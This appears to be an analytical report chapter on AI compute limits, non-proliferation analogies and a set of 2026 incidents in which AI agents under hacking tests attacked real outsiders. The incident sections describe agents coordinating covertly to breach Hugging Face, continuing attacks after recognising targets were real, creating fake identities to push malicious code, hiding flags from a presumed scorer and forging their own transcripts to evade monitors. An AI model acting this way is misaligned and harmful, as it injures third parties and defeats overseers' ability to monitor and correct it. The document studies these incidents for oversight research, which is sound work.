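A fixed limit on chips permits more capable AI as algorithms become more efficient. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from threefold, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used, to about sixtyfold. Comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 could produce a high estimate. Kimi came out less than six months after GPT-5 and used about one eleventh as much computing, yet it scored 148 on Epoch's index to GPT-5's 150. But some of the gains in later models may come from training on the answers of stronger models, which doesn't help anyone build the first model of a given ability. The estimate of GPT-5's computing could also be far off.

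If the computing needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the time that 750 chips would take to train a model as good as GPT-5 after $t$ years is

$$\frac{7}{g^t} \text{ years}.$$

| Time since GPT-5's release | Threefold gain a year | Sixtyfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 7 years |
| One year | 2.3 years | 6 weeks |
| Two years | 9 months | 17 hours |

Seventeen hours is hard to believe, and the faster rate probably can't last for two years. But even at the slower rate, a limit that initially prevents anyone from matching GPT-5 would allow it within two years. To keep the limit equally strict, the government would have to lower it after one year to 250 chips at the slower rate, or to about 12 at the faster one. Nobody could police a limit of 12 chips, because they would fit in two ordinary AI servers.

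### Whether non-proliferation is the wrong model

Horowitz and Kahn compare the nuclear system to an export cartel, whose members sell a material for peaceful use and refuse it to anyone who wants a bomb. A cartel works only if outsiders can't get the material elsewhere, and they argue that AI has no such material. Export controls on chips would at best delay other countries, and they also encourage those countries to make their own.

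Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI rises gradually as models improve. If a model a few months behind is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, then keeping the best chips from them achieves little. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

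Klyman and Piliero likewise consider AI development too diffuse for governments to stop it from spreading. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. But Klyman and Piliero think restricting chips could limit who builds the leading models, even if little can stop those models from spreading after their release. They also look to agreements about behaviour. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships, including advance warning of some manoeuvres, without giving up any ships. Klyman and Piliero suggest that countries could similarly warn each other before beginning a large training run.

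Advocates of controlling computing mostly make a narrower claim than the one their critics attack. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that chips are easier to control than AI's other inputs because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips can be the best available point of control even if they are harder to control than plutonium. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal borrows the bargain behind nuclear non-proliferation. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and withhold chips from countries that stayed out. Hatz notes the objection that such a club of rich states could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear system has.

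In reply to the problem of efficiency, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that a better training method helps a small company match an existing model, but also helps whoever has the most chips build a more capable one. New dangers should therefore tend to appear first at the few companies with the largest data centres, where a government could require tests before release.

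This is a good argument for watching the leading developers. Horowitz and Kahn's objections do little to weaken it, since both writers concede that the most advanced expertise is still scarce. Their objections are much stronger against any plan to keep an ability from spreading once a leading model has it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of leading models for hacking risks don't appear to cover open-weight models.

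The value of a delay of several months depends on the danger. If the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, a delay helps only if people learn to control it in the meantime or decide not to build it. If the danger is hacking, defenders with the leading models can use the time to find and repair flaws. But repairs can help attackers too, as Google's discovery of exploit_agent showed. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users.

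## Do AI systems act against instructions, and how soon are they stopped?

Limits on chips affect who can run a powerful model, but not whether the model does what its operator wants. The comparisons with corporations and with a more intelligent species both assume that a model may have aims of its own and so may act against its operator's wishes. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents had attacked real outsiders during tests of their hacking skills. What the agents were trying to do and how long people took to notice are relevant to both comparisons.

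### Seven hundred agents and a check that did not exist

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never meant to release, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI gave the agents no direct internet access. It also switched off its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do.

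Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. But they all installed software from the same internal store, and on July 8 one agent began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents found this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some reached the internet through flaws in the store's software. From July 11 to 13, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in which passwords and four private collections of code were stolen.

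Of the 1,200 agents that found the board, 700 joined the attack, or 58 percent. If OpenAI launched at least 10,000 agents, no more than 7 percent of the total joined. That figure may understate how willing the others were, since most never had the chance. By the afternoon of July 11, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part. At least one stayed out and called the activity malicious, in a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*.

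In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how their work would be scored. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. They held back because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

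Words like "expected" describe what the agents wrote in their chain of thought, the notes a model produces as it works through a problem. Agents also recognised in those notes that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they joined in anyway. Similarly, the Wells Fargo employees who opened fake accounts knew that the bank forbade it.

Like the bank, OpenAI had rewarded the wrong thing. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that was told during training to recreate a program it couldn't see. The agent found a way to copy the hidden original and was rewarded for it. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer system became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. The test also included exercises that may have been impossible, which made things worse. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93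 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

None of this requires an aim unrelated to the test. Some of what the agents did, though, looks more like a company than a quota. Some risked failing their own exercise to run experiments that would give the group information. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. They cooperated less perfectly than Arbital expected of copies of one AI, since the coordinator noted that too many agents were duplicating each other's work. But they organised a joint project involving hundreds of agents in about three days, which few human organisations could do.

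### Three organisations and an open-source project

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were looking for a flag in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them that this was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

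Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently when they came across signs that a target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in all four it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
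- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That seems fair for the early part of each run, when Opus 4.7 had been mistakenly directed at a real target and had reason to think it was only a test. But Opus 4.7 continued after finding evidence that the target was real.

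AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These percentages are less informative than they look because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

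In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer who had to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to real harm.

AISI's instructions for some runs mistakenly implied that no legitimate solution existed, which explains some of this behaviour. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still acted outside its permitted limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave strangers alone because it had not seen a need to.

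Many of these actions did not break an explicit instruction. Anthropic had set no limits on where its models could look for the flag, and AISI had not forbidden deception. The actions resemble Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of a robot that knocks over a vase because nobody mentioned the vase. Unlike the robot, several of these models wrote that what they were doing, or were about to do, might be wrong. Teaching a model what people would object to has turned out to be easier than getting it to act on that knowledge.

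### How long it took to notice

| Case (2026) | First known act | Operator discovers it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet | May 26 | Around the same time | August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Agents in AISI's tests target outsiders | July 25 | July 28 | August 4 |

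AISI noticed after three days, OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its cases. *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, is the source for the date of AISI's announcement.

Hugging Face detected an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew about it, and it was Hugging Face that stopped it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a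 Chinese open-weight model. Of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, Anthropic had managed to reach two by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

The table probably makes discovery look faster than it is, because it can include only cases that someone has discovered. A table made in June would have left out Anthropic's April incidents, and the current one is missing any incidents that are still hidden.

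These agents were not copying themselves, so θ, the share of spread that happens before anyone can notice, has no exact counterpart here. The nearest is the share of an attack that was over before the operator noticed. That share was the whole attack for Hugging Face and for Anthropic's three organisations, but it was smaller for AISI because its staff interrupted the activity.

The nine days in OpenAI's case are also misleading because the company had earlier warnings. In May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run. The staff on call traced the activity to the message board but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents were using the software store so heavily that it crashed, and investigators then found that agents had taken control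 of it. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, but the agents had a new message board by the following evening.

In an epidemic, noticing cases does not slow the spread unless health workers also isolate patients, however obvious the symptoms are. Similarly, in OpenAI's failure in June, the signs of a problem were visible, but nobody contained the AI system.

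This is partly encouraging, because a company can respond to alarms more cautiously without a scientific breakthrough. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But it also means that a control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening can fail at the deciding step, even at a company with a large security staff and a strong interest in avoiding embarrassment.

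### What stopping the agents involved

The operators moved fairly quickly once they decided to act. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alarm. OpenAI began stopping its test about five and a half hours after the alarm on July 19, and by July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. Six days later it found one more version of the model still in use and shut it down.

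Stopping the agents did not remove the keys and code that their attack had left in OpenAI's software store. On July 19, agents running a different research model found these and used them to regain administrator access. This did not require any of the earlier agents to still be running. In AISI's tests, agents likewise used accounts that an earlier agent had created. An operator therefore has to clean up after each incident, much as a hospital has to disinfect a room after the patient has left. Early on July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. OpenAI then began rebuilding much of the affected system.

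Most of the known damage was repairable. Companies can change stolen passwords and reinstall software, and Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the public models that people download from it. But private code can't become secret again once someone has copied it. The damage might have been worse if the agents had been pursuing a different goal, because they had enough access to harm Hugging Face badly. They were looking for clues about a test score.

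The incidents also led both companies to suspend some of their work. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day its review turned up the first suspicious transcripts. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and it moved the affected weights into restricted storage. It kept ExploitGym switched off and did not automatically allow its less risky hacking tests to restart.

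These decisions weaken the claim that AI companies will never stop, which Swoboda and colleagues based partly on the companies' refusal to pause in 2023. But OpenAI had never meant to release the research model, so the company probably lost less by stopping work on it than it would have by giving up a product. OpenAI also acted only after its agents had attacked someone, and whether it stops next time is still largely its own decision.

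Testing has changed too. AISI said in its report that it would grant internet access only when there was a reason to, and would watch test runs live. On October 1 it published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

OpenAI mainly plans to notice sooner by having other AI systems read its agents' chains of thought. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

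An hour is much better than nine days, but these agents can do a lot in an hour. They posted an average of about 550 messages and files an hour on the main board, and more than 50 of them found it and started taking part within the first few hours. The claim about catching the attack also rests on testing the system against the incident that led OpenAI to expand it, and a known attack is usually easier to recognise than a new one.

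This kind of monitoring works only if models write down what they are doing. The models involved in the attack did, and OpenAI found them "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the automated scorer. It saw little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers. These agents were not the worst case in the comparison with viruses, a system that plans to stay hidden until it is too late, which would push θ close to one. However, OpenAI has since said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had become harder to monitor.

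Agents may also interfere with the records people rely on. METR found that the agents had researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts to hide how they had obtained their flags. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in at least one place, making the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the forgeries METR saw were small. OpenAI said none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both statements can be true if OpenAI keeps another record that the agents couldn't reach. Its monitoring would then depend on keeping that record inaccessible to them.

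### Genies and warning shots

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls what these agents did "genie behavior". People who are less alarmed can point out that the agents were pursuing assigned tasks, though they took them much too far. All the attacks happened in hacking tests, where a model's task is to break into things. The operators had removed safeguards that customers' models have, and some of the exercises were impossible or badly set up. AISI said it had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

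There is some direct evidence that the safeguards reduce misbehavior. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems it should leave alone during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. But if safeguards cut the share of agents that misbehave from, say, 3 percent to 0.03 percent, a million agents facing equally frustrating tasks would still cause 300 incidents. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, since most customers don't set their agents impossible hacking exercises, but nobody has published it.

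One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was much more worried and called the attack "a major warning shot", possibly the last. The timing of the discoveries supports this worry more than the AI systems' motives do. OpenAI missed or dismissed several warnings, Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and Anthropic might not have checked its old transcripts if OpenAI had kept quiet. AISI noted that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented a worse outcome, and that a more capable agent might have succeeded.

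Outsiders also know only what the developers let them find out. OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. It also admits that when making some decisions about wording and redactions, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. A commenter on LessWrong praised the work but wanted the law to require independent investigations after serious incidents, like those that follow plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability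 to run the models and search their training data, all of which a company can still refuse.

The calmer account is probably right about why the agents did it. Nobody has shown that any of them had a lasting goal of its own, and agents that were misled by an imaginary scorer give little support to the comparison with a rival species. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the standard fear about AI, as in the example of the strawberry-picking machine, is about a system that pursues its assigned goal without regard for anything else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that dangerous behaviour doesn't require malice, since a system that follows instructions too literally can do as much damage as a hostile one.

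Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that a serious accident, its spread, people's failure to stop it, and the loss of any chance to recover each need separate evidence. The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that agents will sometimes cause trouble nobody asked for, and that operators can be slow to notice. In none of these incidents were people unable to stop an agent after deciding to, or unable to recover afterwards.

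### Evidence that would favour one view

Resistance to being stopped in ordinary use, with the normal safeguards on, would be the clearest sign that the worried side is right. Some experiments already suggest such resistance. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, found that agents often continued with restricted tasks after being told to stop or stay within limits, although the researchers had designed the tasks to put the agents under pressure. An agent that works around an instruction to stop is still controllable if its operator can cut the power. It becomes much more dangerous if it has spread to machines that the operator can't reach, as some agents have done in replication experiments.

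Harm that continues after a shutdown would also matter. The keys that one group of agents left for another are a mild example, which OpenAI dealt with by cleaning up and rebuilding its systems. It would be far more worrying if investigators kept finding working back doors in other companies' networks months after the agents that made them were shut down.

Early evidence conflicts on whether this behaviour is getting better or worse from one model to the next. Of the three Anthropic models tested, only the newest stopped by itself, but that comparison rests on six runs of three different exercises. The institute reported on September 28 that in simulations GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding supports the more pessimistic view, and it is probably better evidence than Anthropic's because a single evaluation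 compared the models. Repeating such simulations on each new model, with the usual safeguards on, would show whether the safeguards keep up as models improve.

Discovery times could also settle part of the argument, but only if companies publish both the date of the first act and the date they found it, and keep searching old records for cases they missed. If operators caught a run of incidents within an hour, that would support the optimist, especially if the agents had become more capable over the same period. If delays were short only when agents made no effort to hide, they would be weak evidence of how quickly operators would catch agents that did.
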